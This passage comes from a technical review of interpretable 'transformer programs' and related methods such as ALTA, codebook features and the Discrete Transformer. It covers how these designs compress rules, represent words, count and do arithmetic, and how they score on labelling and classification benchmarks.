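Each rule uses one hidden unit in the compiled network. For a rule with four conditions, the unit counts how many are true and subtracts 3. The result is 1 if all four are true and at most 0 otherwise, and the network replaces negative results with 0. The width of the layer therefore depends on the number of rules, not the number of combinations.

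ALTA also supports loops, which RASP lacks. All layers of the compiled transformer have the same weights, so running another layer applies the same rules again. The program names a variable that marks a position as finished, and the model can stop once every position has this mark. One example determines whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. At the start, only the first position is finished. In each round, an unfinished position whose left neighbour is finished flips its own bit if the neighbour's bit is 1, and then marks itself as finished:

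| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After round 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After round 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last bit is 0, so the number of ones is even. The program needs seven rules. Two flip the bit, one sets the mark, and four clear the values that the attention heads fetched, so that the heads can write new ones in the next round. A string of N bits takes N − 1 rounds but no extra rules.

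An attention head in ALTA can only match keys that equal the query or, if the query is a set, belong to it. The rules or the variables' starting values have to encode any other relation. In the example above, each position starts with its left neighbour's index stored in a variable, so the head only has to test for equality. A complicated predicate is therefore handled in another part of the program, where it may take up less space if the relation is simple.

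Shaw and colleagues report their largest saving on SCAN, a set of tasks that translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Their program first parses the command's grammar and then produces the actions one by one. Its variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations, but the compiled feed-forward layer has fewer than 2,000 hidden units. The program solves every example in the dataset, but it needs up to 512 layers for the longest ones because it divides the work into many small steps.

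This saving requires someone to know which variables matter in each rule. ALTA can also derive the rules from an ordinary Python function, but it does so by running the function on every combination of values, which brings back the original problem. Shaw and colleagues therefore counted hidden units in programs with directly written rules. Nobody writes the rules of a transformer program in advance, so either training would have to produce sparse rules or a script would have to find them in the trained layers.

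Experiments in the ALTA paper suggest that ordinary training does not favour programs with few rules. Ordinary transformers trained on the even-or-odd task with strings of up to 20 bits failed on strings with more ones than they had seen. A different ALTA program, which counts all the ones in a single layer and looks up whether the total is even, fails in the same way. Reduced to what the training data requires, this counting program has 31 rules, while a version of the step-by-step program has only seven. Training seems to have favoured the method with fewer layers rather than the one with fewer rules. The evidence comes from one simple task and from models without the constraints of a transformer program, but it is a reason to doubt that sparse rules would appear by themselves.

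### Functions that follow no pattern

All these remedies rely on many inputs having the same result, or on results that follow a simple formula, such as adding 1 to a number. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) describes a later version of the ALTA compiler in which a rule can add a fixed number to a numerical variable. Two rules, one for +1 and one for −1, then cover every starting value, and the number of weights does not grow with the variable's range.

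Words often lack such a formula when a program treats them as indivisible tokens. The rule for English plurals is simple if the program can add an "s" to a word's letters, but if "cat", "cats", "dog" and "dogs" are four unrelated tokens, it needs a separate case for every noun. Merging these cases doesn't help because each noun has a different plural, and a default can cover only one of them. Pairs of words also have exceptions, such as "hot dog", which isn't a kind of dog. By contrast, a layer that only checks whether a word is a number gives the same output for thousands of words, so a default can cover most of its table.

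Compression also has a mathematical limit. If each row of a table can have any of k outputs, independently of the other rows, no notation can describe most tables in much less than log₂ k bits per row. For two inputs and k = 10,000, that is about 13.3 bits per row, or 166 megabytes for the whole table, only slightly less than the 200 megabytes of the uncompressed version.

Learned tables are not arbitrary in this way. The network with 64 hidden units produces all 100 million rows from 1.92 million weights, so the weights are already a much shorter description of the table. But a person can't read the rules from the weights, which is why the method is meant to replace them. A larger program would therefore need a description of its tables that is both short and readable, and the size of a table alone doesn't determine whether one exists.

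Lookup tables in ordinary language models grow in the same way, and limiting their size has meant losing precision. *Lookup-Table Recurrent Language Models for Long Tail Speech Recognition* (2021) describes a speech recognition system that looks up a vector for the last n tokens. A vocabulary of V tokens has V^n such sequences, which is too many to give each its own row. The system instead uses a formula called a hash to assign every sequence to a row in a table of fixed size. For pairs, the formula multiplies the second token's number by V, adds the first token's number and takes the remainder after division by the number of rows. With ten tokens and seven rows, the pair (3, 4) gives 43 and the pair (8, 0) gives 8. Both leave a remainder of 1, so the two unrelated pairs share a row. The system became more accurate when a larger table reduced such collisions.

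*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) uses the same idea in a large language model, with a component called Engram. As *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) explains, Engram first assigns the same number to variants of a word, such as its capitalized and lowercase forms. It then looks up each sequence with several hashes, so two sequences that share a row in one table usually have separate rows in another. A gate weakens any result that does not fit the context.

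A transformer program could in principle use a hash too. A hash always maps the same input to the same row, so the Python code could reproduce it exactly and remain equivalent to the hard model. But each row would then stand for unrelated word pairs, and a reader could no longer interpret it as a rule. All the pairs in a row would also have to share one categorical output, whereas Engram retrieves vectors that later parts of the model can weaken or combine.

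Grouping words by similarity makes the rows easier to interpret. Friedman and colleagues did this for their language tasks, describing each of 10,000 words with several variables that have only 32 or 64 values apiece.

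## Fitting a natural-language vocabulary into a few categories

Friedman and colleagues describe each word by several variables, which they call a factored embedding. Their best model for labelling names in news text uses four variables per word, with 32 possible values each. One word might have the values 3, 17, 0 and 25, and another 3, 4, 0 and 9. In the extracted program, the embedding is a table of 10,000 words with four entries per word.

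Training chooses these values, starting from GloVe, a published set of word vectors with 300 numbers per word. The vectors reflect how often words occur near each other in large collections of text. Words with similar uses have similar vectors, so they are likely to share values in some of the variables. Training on the task then adjusts which words share values.

Four variables with 32 values each allow 32⁴ = 1,048,576 combinations, about 105 for every word in the vocabulary, so each word could have its own combination. A predicate has 1,024 trained entries instead of the 100 million it would need at k = 10,000. The vector at each position holds the four word variables, the position, 16 head outputs and two feed-forward outputs, for a total of 23 × 32 = 736 entries. The position variable also has 32 values, which limits a sentence to 30 words plus a start and an end marker.

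But no attention head or feed-forward layer reads the whole combination. A head compares one variable of the query with one variable of the key, and on average about 312 words share each value. A feed-forward layer reads two variables and can distinguish 1,024 pairs of values, so on average nearly ten words share each pair. Adding layers does not remove this limit, because every output is again a variable with 32 values. Such a variable carries 5 bits of information, but identifying one of 10,000 words takes about 13.3 bits, so no single variable in the program can record which word is at a position.

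### Words that share values

Friedman and colleagues print part of the embedding table from another program, which classifies questions by the type of answer they call for. These are six of its words:

| Word | Variable 0 | Variable 1 | Variable 2 | Variable 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| how | 7 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| people | 7 | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| year | 7 | 6 | 6 | 14 |
| time | 7 | 6 | 15 | 0 |
| when | 7 | 6 | 14 | 6 |
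| date | 7 | 6 | 14 | 6 |

A head that reads variable 0 treats all six words alike. A head that reads variable 1 can separate "how" and "people" from the rest, but it can't distinguish "year", "time", "when" and "date" from one another. "When" and "date" have the same value in all four variables, so no rule in this program can distinguish them. The values in the printed excerpt go no higher than 15, although the paper gives k as 64 for these tasks. Even with only 16 values each, four variables allow 65,536 combinations, far more than there are words. "When" and "date" probably share a combination because both suggest a numerical answer and separating them would not have improved performance on the task.

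Each head copies only one variable, so a program also needs four heads with the same predicate to copy a whole word from another position. The best name-labelling model has eight heads per layer, so copying both the previous word and the next word in full would use every head in a layer.

Finding an earlier occurrence of the same word is harder still. The letter-number program did this for "a1b2b2a" with one head, because one variable held the whole token. When a word is split across several variables, a head can match on only one of them. Suppose a word reappears after 20 other words, and all 32 values of the matched variable are equally common. The chance that at least one of those 20 words has the same value is 1 − (31/32)²⁰, or about 47%. The head would then select one of them instead of the earlier occurrence, because it takes the nearest match. Using four heads that each match a different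 variable doesn't solve the problem, since they may select four different words.

The final classifier reads all four variables, but it scores each one separately and adds the scores. If four words differ in only two variables, with the values (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2), the scores of the first and last words must add up to the same total as the scores of the middle two. The classifier therefore can't mark the first and last as place names and reject the other two, unless a feed-forward layer has already combined the two variables or the surrounding words help. Training can often avoid this conflict by assigning the words different values, but this gets harder as a task requires more distinctions.

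### Labelling names in news text

The name-labelling (named entity recognition) experiment used CoNLL-2003, a standard dataset of English Reuters news articles with 14,041 training sentences. Each word gets one of nine labels. One means that the word is not part of a name, and the other eight mark the first or a later word of a person, organisation, location or miscellaneous name.

Friedman and colleagues simplified the text by removing sentences longer than 30 words and replacing every word outside the 10,000 most common with a single "unknown" token. They also replaced every run of digits with "#", so "19.99" became "#.#". Many names are rare words, so a program often has to label an unknown token from its neighbours alone.

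Lai-Dang and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with ordinary transformer programs and with their adaptive version. In the table, precision is the share of the names the model marks that are correct, recall is the share of the actual names that it finds, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-by-word baseline, 2023 | 82.8 | 55.1 | 66.2 |
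| Standard transformer, 2023 | 80.4 | 62.7 | 70.5 |
| Transformer program, 2023 | 81.0 | 71.8 | 76.1 |
| Standard transformer, 2025 | 71.1 | 62.5 | 66.6 |
| Transformer program, 2025 | 78.9 | 72.9 | 75.8 |
| Adaptive transformer program, 2025 | 77.2 | 73.2 | 75.1 |

The word-by-word baseline gives each word the label it had most often in the training data and ignores the rest of the sentence. The transformer program beat this baseline by almost ten points in 2023, mainly because it found more of the names, so it clearly uses context. Ordinary transformer programs scored almost the same in 2025, so this is one of the more reproducible findings about them. The adaptive version did not improve on that result.

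The lead over the standard transformer is less impressive than it looks. In 2025 the standard transformer scored 66.6, about the same as a baseline that looks at one word at a time. It was a small network that started from GloVe vectors and learned everything else from at most 15,000 sentences. In the 2023 comparison, Friedman and colleagues also tried 54 combinations of settings for the transformer program and 18 for the standard model, although they could pick the standard model's best checkpoint from training. With so little data, coarse word categories may help, because they leave less room to memorise individual words. The result suggests that the constraints do little harm to performance on this task at this size, but it doesn't show how a transformer program compares with a strong labelling system.

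### Naming the word groups

A factored embedding is readable only if people can tell what each value stands for. Friedman and colleagues list the most common words for several values of one variable in the name-labelling program. The table shows six of these word groups, each with the description that seems to fit best.

| Value | Most common words | Possible description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the unknown token, Johnson, Morris, Service | surnames and rare words |
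| 2 | the start and end markers, Bank, York, Commission | last words of longer names |
| 3 | at, AT, In, Saturday, match, At | prepositions, with exceptions |
| 6 | Akram, TORONTO, BALTIMORE, BOSTON | cities in capitals, with an exception |
| 7 | said, 's, has, 0th, other, shares | none |
| 9 | Australia, France, Spain, England | countries |

Only the last group has a clear name, and some words that fit that name are in another group. "Netherlands" and "Finland" belong to value 10, together with "countries" and "Kurdish". The lists show only four to six of the roughly 300 words in an average group. A description that fits the most common words may not fit many of the others, and Friedman and colleagues did not measure how often it fails.

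The groups still make parts of the program easier to follow. One head copies this variable from the previous word, and the classifier raises the score for "first word of a location" if the value is 3. A reader can understand this as "a word after 'at' or 'In' is more likely to be a place", but the rule also applies after "Saturday" and "match", where a team name might be just as likely. Other variables may correct the error, so a reader who wants to know what the program does with "Saturday" has to check all of them.

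### Classifying sentences

Friedman and colleagues also trained transformer programs to classify short texts from four datasets: TREC (six types of question), MR (positive and negative film reviews), Subj (subjective and objective sentences) and AG News (four news topics). The vocabulary was again the 10,000 most common words, and texts could be up to 64 words long. Each program averages the final vectors of all positions and passes the result to a classifier. If three words in a ten-word sentence have the value 7 in some variable, the entry for that value in the average is 0.3.

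The bag-of-words baseline is a Naive Bayes classifier, which uses how often each word occurs in a text and ignores word order. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | TREC | MR | Subj | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words, 2023 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 92.6 | 89.6 |
| Standard transformer, 2023 | 88.6 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 91.7 |
| Transformer program, 2023 | 85.6 | 77.9 | 93.0 | 90.8 |
| Standard transformer, 2025 | 83.4 | 75.9 | 90.9 | 89.1 |
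| Transformer program, 2025 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 92.3 | 90.3 |
| Adaptive transformer program, 2025 | 83.6 | 77.9 | 90.4 | 90.0 |

On MR, Subj and AG News, the 2023 transformer programs beat the bag-of-words baseline by 0.1, 0.4 and 1.2 points. The standard transformers did no better on MR and Subj. A model can do well on these datasets by knowing which words are positive, subjective or typical of sports news, so they are a weak test of whether it can combine words. Lai-Dang and colleagues report no bag-of-words baseline, but the 2023 baseline would match or beat most of their results on MR and Subj. The main gain from their method was shorter programs. On TREC, by their count, it shortened the program from 5,520 lines to 827 and lost 0.6 points of accuracy.

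On TREC, by contrast, the transformer program beat the bag of words by almost 11 points, and the extracted code shows one likely reason. A head in the second layer copies variable 0 from positions near the start of the question, usually the first or the fourth. In a question that begins "how many people", the head copies the value 7 to the later word "world". The word's own values are evidence that the answer is a location, but the copied 7 raises the score for a number. The program is using context here, although it needs only rough information about how the question began.

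The five language tasks each have between two and nine possible answers, so a program can discard most differences between words and still choose well, as the program that merged "when" and "date" does. A language model has to choose among all the words in its vocabulary, so it can't discard most of those differences and still predict well.

### What next-word prediction would add

A language model reads a text and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability, between 0 and 1, of coming next (*Behavior Trees Enable Structured Programming of Language Model Agents*, 2024). In text generally, most tokens have a negligible probability (*Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, 2026), but which tokens are likely depends on the context. For example, after "the match ended in a", "draw" should get a high probability, "defeat" a lower one and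 "Finland" almost none.

A transformer program can already produce graded probabilities, because training treats the scores from its final classifier as probabilities. But the classifier becomes hard to read when there are many possible answers. With 736 vector entries, a classifier for nine labels has 6,624 weights, while one for 10,000 words has 7.36 million. A computer can handle that many easily, but a reader would have to follow 10,000 sums for each prediction, each adding 23 decimal numbers, one for each variable. Much of the model's information about language could end up in these weights instead of in the rules.

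Predicting the four word variables instead of the word itself would reduce the classifier to 736 × 128 = 94,208 weights, but predicting them independently can assign probability to the wrong combinations of values. Suppose "cat" has the values (1, 1) in two variables, "dog" has (2, 2), and each word should get a probability of one half. The classifier would assign one half to each value in each variable, and therefore one quarter to each of the four combinations. Half of the probability would go to (1, 2) and (2, 1), which may belong to unrelated words or to none. Predicting the variables one after another would avoid this but would require extra steps for every word.

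The input side also needs more detail, because the program must predict the same continuation after any two words with the same combination of values. All rare words share the "unknown" token, so the program could neither distinguish nor produce them. Lee and colleagues found a small version of the output problem in a counting program. It counted seven copies of a symbol correctly but output six, because no training example had the answer seven and the classifier had no entry for it.

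Lai-Dang and colleagues note that their framework also lacks a mechanism for generating text of varying length, as translation requires. This seems a smaller obstacle, because an ordinary loop could add each predicted word to the input and run the program again until the text reaches the maximum length. Such a loop requires a mask that hides later positions, which the letter-number program already used.

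Nobody appears to have published a transformer program trained as a language model. The 2023 and 2025 papers go no further than labelling and classification, and Lee and colleagues' October 2026 study covers only algorithmic tasks. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), which uses a related method, extracts programs from ordinary transformers that each learned a single synthetic task, and leaves language models to future research.

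Another experiment suggests that the difficulty of training is not the only cause of the gap. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote transformer weights directly in code, without training. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 100% in all 26 runs on algorithmic tasks, and its smallest perfect models had a median of 166 parameters. On four language classification tasks, its models had about 190,000 parameters and made many more errors. On one of these tasks, recognising paraphrases, they did worse than always giving the most common answer. The best sentiment model matches the text against 1,515 word patterns that the agent wrote out, and it reverses positive evidence after a negation. The agent could follow a known algorithm for sorting or multiplication, but for sentiment it had to list many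 separate facts about words. Next-word prediction would probably require far more such facts.

### Discrete codes inside language models

Researchers have made parts of real language models discrete by giving up the requirement that the whole network become a program. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) added codebooks to trained transformers. A codebook is a list of vectors called codes. The model compares an attention head's output vector with every code in that head's codebook, then passes on the sum of a fixed number of the most similar codes, for example eight, instead of the original vector. Feed-forward layers can also have codebooks. Tamkin and colleagues then trained the whole network further so that it could work with these restricted outputs.

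Their largest model had 410 million parameters and predicted text from Wikipedia articles. Lower loss is better, and accuracy is the share of next tokens that the model predicted correctly.

| Model | Loss | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 410 million parameters | 2.41 | 50.52 |
| Ordinary, 160 million parameters | 2.72 | 46.75 |
| 410 million, 8 codes per attention head | 2.74 | 46.68 |
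| 410 million, 64 codes per attention head | 2.55 | 48.44 |
| 410 million, 100 codes per feed-forward layer | 3.03 | 42.47 |
| 410 million, feed-forward outputs in 16 groups of 64 codes | 2.57 | 48.46 |

With eight codes per head, the model did only about as well as an ordinary model less than half its size, though Tamkin and colleagues call the loss of performance modest. Allowing more codes recovered about half of the lost accuracy but made each output a more complicated mixture.

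A smaller experiment used a representation closer to the variables of a transformer program. Tamkin and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on random walks through 100 numbered states, where each state allows only ten next states. The ordinary model made a permitted move 96.77% of the time. Adding a codebook of 10,000 codes after every attention head and feed-forward layer, with only one code active in each, reduced this to 63.65%. A codebook with one active code resembles a categorical variable with k = 10,000. With 128 active codes from larger codebooks, the rate was 95.82%.

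The codes correspond to recognisable features of text, such as months of the year or names that begin with "B". They also influence what the model writes. When Tamkin and colleagues switched on the codes for football throughout a text, the share of generated texts that mentioned football rose from 7.5% to 95%. But some codes are active on unexpected words, such as a code for fighting that was active on "the" but not on "quarrel" next to it.

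A codebook makes the choice of codes discrete but leaves most of the computation unchanged. The codes are vectors of real numbers. Their sums go into an ordinary residual stream, where the contributions of different layers overlap, and attention still computes continuous weights from that stream. In the Wikipedia comparison, either the attention heads or the feed-forward layers had codebooks, never both. Even if one codebook were the next layer's only input, a script could not write out that layer as a table, because eight codes from a list of 10,000 can form about 2.5 × 10²⁷ combinations.

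Later work has mostly used codebooks to describe language models. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) assigns words to codes according to their context. The word "entertainment" got one code in a negative film review and another in a positive one, whereas a factored embedding gives a word the same values in every sentence. But the groups were far from pure, with label purity (how far the words assigned to a code share one label) ranging from 0.60 to 0.76 depending on the model and dataset. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) uses codebooks to turn written reasoning steps into a sequence of discrete tokens. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) takes the vectors from one layer of a language model, assigns each to its nearest code and trains a decoder to reconstruct the original vectors. The language model stays frozen, so its own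 computation remains continuous.

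## Counting, arithmetic and continuous quantities

The values of a categorical variable are only labels. Labels are enough for grouping words, but numbers also have an order and can be added. If a categorical variable holds 3, nothing in the program places it before 4 or makes it half of 6, so a lookup table has to list every such fact. Transformer programs therefore have separate numerical variables, but these can do little except count.

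### Why copying one value makes counting hard

A categorical attention head selects one position and copies its value. A head that selects an "a" returns "a" whether the input contains one "a" or twenty. A standard attention head averages over many positions. If each "a" contributes 1 and every other letter 0, the average is 4/6 for "aabaca" and 3/6 for "aabbca", so the output depends on the number of matches.

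A program with one layer and four categorical heads illustrates the loss. Suppose that it must output, at the last position of a 16-bit string, whether the number of ones is even, and that the two positions before the last hold a 0 and a 1. A head that looks for a 0 or a 1 selects the nearest match, which is in one of these two positions. A head that matches on positions reads one fixed position. The four heads can therefore read at most four positions besides the last three, so at least nine bits have no effect on the program's answer. Flipping any one of them changes the correct answer but not the program's.

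More layers reduce the disadvantage, because later heads can copy what earlier heads have gathered, but they do not eliminate it. For the general result that hard-attention transformers are less expressive than standard ones, Friedman and colleagues cite *Theoretical limitations of self-attention in neural sequence models* by Hahn (2020) and *Formal language recognition by hard attention transformers* by Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022).

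If the maximum length is fixed, a program can still count by reading every position separately. For the Histogram task with seven letters, seven heads can each copy the letter from one position, and seven lookup tables can check whether it equals the current letter. The final classifier adds up scores, so it can turn the seven results into a count. For example, it can give each possible answer c a score of 2c for every match and subtract c² from the total. Three matches then give the answers 2, 3 and 4 the scores 8, 9 and 8, so the classifier chooses 3. But this method needs one more head and one more table for each additional position.

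### Training without numerical variables

Friedman and colleagues tested how much the numerical variables contribute by training programs with only categorical heads and tables. The table gives token accuracy in percent for the best program of each kind.

| Task | With numerical variables | Categorical only |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 99.79 | 99.75 |
| Histogram | 100.00 | 83.20 |
| Double histogram | 98.40 | 55.89 |
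| Sort | 99.83 | 99.99 |
| Most frequent | 75.69 | 64.13 |
| One bracket type | 99.30 | 99.43 |
| Two bracket types | 99.09 | 99.17 |

Only the three counting tasks got worse. The result for Histogram is the most reliable, because ordinary transformer programs score close to 100% on it in every study. Results on Double histogram vary so much between starting points that luck may account for part of the 42-point difference.

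The bracket results are more surprising because the programs did just as well without numbers, even though Friedman and colleagues point out that the most natural solution is to count unmatched brackets. The strings had at most 16 symbols, so patterns of nearby brackets may be enough for most of them.

Categorical parts can also do better than the 83.20% on Histogram. The method with seven heads and seven tables fits into two layers with eight heads and four tables each, within the range Friedman and colleagues searched. Training therefore missed a perfect solution, so the numerical head helped partly by making a good program easier to find.

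### How the range of a sum grows

Numerical heads return integers with a known upper bound, so a script can list every input of the feed-forward layers that read them. Counts go up to N, the maximum sequence length, and sums of counts go up to N². Each further layer can multiply the bound by N, so a third-layer head that adds those sums can reach N³. Since zero is also possible, a table with two inputs of the same kind has (N + 1)² rows for counts, (N² + 1)² for sums of counts, and (N³ + 1)² for the third-layer sums.

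| Inputs of the table | Rows at N = 8 | Rows at N = 16 | Rows at N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two counts | 81 | 289 | 1 million |
| Two sums of counts | 4,225 | 66,049 | 1 trillion |
| Two sums of those sums | 263,169 | 16,785,409 | 10¹⁸ |

A categorical table at N = 16 has 256 rows in any layer. Numerical tables are about as small in the first layer but grow quickly with depth, which is a drawback for a design that needs depth to combine simple steps.

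Many of these rows can never occur. Lee and colleagues traced a Histogram program on an input of seven identical symbols. One head counted seven at every position, and a later head added up the seven counts to get 49. When both heads match equal tokens, the second result is always the square of the first, so only eight of the 50 values from 0 to 49 are possible. A script that used this fact could write a much shorter table, but it would have to analyse how the two heads work together instead of multiplying their bounds.

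Numerical variables are also limited because a feed-forward layer can read two numbers, but its output is always categorical. If a position holds counts of 5 and 9, a table can map the pair to a category that stands for 14, provided k is large enough, but no numerical head can later add that 14 to anything. The program's only numerical operation is adding across positions, so it cannot store the difference, product or average of two numbers as a numerical variable.

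### The missing "less than"

Sorting and ranking depend on comparisons. In the RASP solution for sorting, a head counts how many tokens are smaller than the current one, and this count is the token's index in the output. In "cbad", two letters are smaller than "c", so "c" goes to index 2. This comparison requires the predicate "less than", which no single head in a transformer program can express.

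Lee and colleagues' hand-written sorting program works around this by counting each symbol in the vocabulary with a separate numerical head. It then computes cumulative counts and uses a lookup table to find the symbol for each place. In "cbad", the cumulative counts for "a", "b", "c" and "d" are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so index 2 gets "c", the first symbol whose cumulative count is greater than 2. The program has only three layers, but each layer needs 16 of these heads for a vocabulary of 16 symbols and 10,000 for a vocabulary of 10,000.

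Trained programs can do well on short strings without a full set of comparisons. One Sort program examined by Friedman and colleagues was more than 99% accurate using partial rules. One of its heads checks for a 1 when the program is filling the first two places and for a 4 when it is filling places three to six. If the symbol is present, the classifier raises its score for those places. With only a few symbols, enough of these rules can give the right answer in almost every case, but a larger vocabulary would need many more.

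Comparing two counts at the same position is easier, since a table of 289 rows can do it at N = 16. Without such a table, the classifier can identify the most frequent token by using each token's count as its score. It cannot identify the second most frequent token from the counts, because its scores are weighted sums of them. The correct answer is "a" for both "aaabbbb" and "aaacccc", so "a" would need the highest score in both. The counts in "aaabbcc" are the average of the counts in those two strings, so "a" would also score highest there, although it is the most frequent letter.

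Lee and colleagues found an error of this kind in a trained program. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the correct ranking is 4, 3, 1, but the program returned 4, 4, 1. One head had correctly counted four 4s. The rest of the program scored 3 slightly above 4 for second place, at 15.894 against 15.797. The count then lowered the score for 3 by 8.584 and the score for 4 by only 1.445, so the program put 4 in second place too. This single trace shows that a program can count correctly and still rank incorrectly. It doesn't show that the classifier's limit caused the error, because the program also had lookup tables that could have compared counts.

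### Carrying a digit

Adding written numbers requires hardly any counting. Each column has two digits, and a table of 100 rows gives their sum. The difficulty is the carry, which may depend on digits far to the right.

The hand-written addition program by Lee and colleagues uses only categorical variables, with one head per layer. It first brings the two digits of each column together and sorts the columns into three types. A column whose sum is 10 or more always sends a carry to the left, and a column whose sum is 8 or less never does. If the sum is 9, the column sends a carry only if it receives one.

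The sum 555 + 445 shows why this takes many layers. The table traces whether each column sends a carry:

| Stage | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the column's digits | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Before any carry moves | depends on tens | depends on units | yes |
| After one carry layer | depends on tens | yes | yes |
| After two carry layers | yes | yes | yes |

A third carry layer moves the carry from the hundreds place to the thousands place. Each column then adds the carry it received and keeps the last digit, which gives 1000. For operands with n digits, n layers pass the carries along and two more gather the digits and assemble the answer, so the program has n + 2 layers, or 22 for twenty-digit numbers.

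Lee and colleagues do not claim that this depth is the minimum, and a standard trick from computer hardware suggests that it isn't. Each undecided column could be combined with the column one place to its right in the first round, two places in the next, then four, then eight. If both columns are undecided, the result is still undecided, but it covers twice as many columns as before. Depth would then grow with the logarithm of the number of digits, so sixteen columns would take about four rounds instead of sixteen. A transformer program could do this because a head can fetch a value from a fixed distance and a table with nine rows can combine two column types.

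### What trained programs learned about addition

The hand-written program needs only four layers to add two-digit numbers, and Lee and colleagues trained models of that depth. The best baseline still got 2.73% of whole sums right, and three models scored zero across five starting points.

They then changed how often each combination of operand lengths appeared in the data. In the new mix, 55% of the sums had two two-digit operands, 25% had two one-digit operands, and the rest had one of each. Accuracy rose to 58.48%, and a final recipe reached 76.30%. Several other settings changed along the way:

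| | Baseline | New length mix | Final recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sums correct (%) | 2.73 | 58.48 | 76.30 |
| Examples requested | 20,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| k | 13 | 16 | 16 |
| Heads per layer | 16 | 16 | 24 |
| Feed-forward layers per layer | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Passes through the data | 250 | 250 | 150 |

Because of these changes, the results don't show how much the new length mix achieved by itself. It is also hard to tell from them whether the programs learned a general method. Without leading zeros, there are only 10,000 possible sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so a set of 50,000 examples must repeat many of them. Lee and colleagues did not keep training and test sums apart in these runs, so the final model was probably tested mostly on sums it had trained on, and it still got almost a quarter of the test sums wrong.

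One of the program's mistakes is 19 + 22 = 31, where the units digit is correct but the carry into the tens is lost. On addition with hints, sequence accuracy rose from 39.66% to 65.20% with the new length mix and to 84.22% with the final recipe, which again included other changes. The final model gave 107 for 9 + 99, so it handled the carries but got the units digit wrong. The hints may have been misleading here, because the letters start from the left of each number, so the 9 in "9" has the same letter as the tens digit of "99".

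Lee and colleagues also tried position coupling, which gives digits in the same column the same position label and comes from earlier work on ordinary transformers. This should make the right digit easier to find, but average token accuracy was 90.87% with it and 91.61% without it. Another run with an added training penalty reached 93.03%, but it also used more data and twice as many passes through the data, so the gain may not have come from the penalty.

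### Numbers that are not integers

Friedman and colleagues considered allowing numerical inputs other than `ones`, as RASP does, and selecting them during training. They warned that the feed-forward layers might then be impossible to write out as tables. Lai-Dang and colleagues took a step in this direction in 2025 with position-aware numerical attention.

Their head has the same kind of predicate and still adds up values over all matching positions, but it first combines each value with a partly learned encoding of its position. The output at position i is the sum over all j of S(i, j) × v(j), where S(i, j) is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and v(j) is the value at j combined with its position encoding. If each value is 1 and the encoding adds 0.1 for each step from the start, matches at positions 2 and 5 give 1.2 + 1.5 = 2.7, and matches at 6 and 7 give 1.6 + 1.7 = 3.3. Without the encoding,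 both sums would be 2. The output therefore depends on where the matches are as well as how many there are.

This extra information makes the tables larger. An ordinary counting head has 17 possible outputs at N = 16. If every set of matching positions gives a different sum, a position-aware head has up to 2¹⁶ = 65,536. A table that reads two such heads could need about 4.3 billion rows instead of 289, before any later head adds up the results. The number of possible values is still finite because the encodings are fixed after training, but it can double with each additional position. Lai-Dang and colleagues do not explain how their extraction handles feed-forward layers that read these values.

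The benefit they measured is small. On Most frequent, they trained programs with and without each of their changes:

| Changes included | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 76.44 |
| Position-aware attention only | 76.26 |
| The other two changes only | 78.25 |
| All three | 80.80 |

Position-aware attention made no real difference alone but added about 2.5 points when combined with the other two changes. Lai-Dang and colleagues do not state how many starting points they used, so that gain could be chance. They ran this test on only one task, so their larger improvement on Double histogram may come from any of the changes. They list miscounted tokens among the remaining errors and suggest that these often occur when the numerical attention is too simple.

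### The Discrete Transformer

*Weights to Code* goes further and drops the tables for numbers altogether. In its Discrete Transformer, every variable is a single number, which need not be an integer. As in a transformer program, each component selects the variables it reads, appends its output as a new variable and settles on discrete choices as the temperature falls.

Attention and feed-forward layers have strictly separate roles. An attention head selects one position and copies a number from it unchanged. It does not add up values over all matches, so it cannot count the way the numerical head of a transformer program does. Small feed-forward networks, which typically read two numbers and return one, do most of the arithmetic. The model's answer is a weighted sum of all the variables, and this sum can also do simple arithmetic.

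*Weights to Code* starts extraction with the attention heads, using a method it calls hypothesis testing. The method runs the network on validation data and checks whether each head either looks back by a fixed number of positions or selects the largest or smallest number in a window of recent positions. A head passes if it follows one of these patterns in a large share of cases. Some heads matched neither pattern, but the paper reports that they had no meaningful effect on the answers.

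For each feed-forward network, the researchers record pairs of inputs and outputs and use PySR, a symbolic regression program, to search for a formula that fits them. PySR builds candidate formulas from operations such as addition and multiplication, keeps the better ones and varies them. Finally, the extraction works backwards from the answer, leaves out variables with very small weights and replaces each remaining variable with its rule or formula. This takes between a few minutes and several tens of minutes per model.

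One simple task is adding the last two numbers in a sequence. The attention heads copy the previous number, and the formula simplifies to x(t) + x(t − 1). A lookup table for this task would grow with the square of the number range, but the formula stays the same length.

The model also learned to find the larger of two numbers. The extracted formula simplifies to x(t − 1) + ReLU(x(t) − x(t − 1)), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. If the previous number is 3 and the current one is 7, this gives 3 + 4 = 7. If the order is reversed, it gives 7 + 0 = 7. When the researchers removed the feed-forward networks, the model solved the task with an attention head that copied the larger number directly.

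### Running totals and formulas with a limited range

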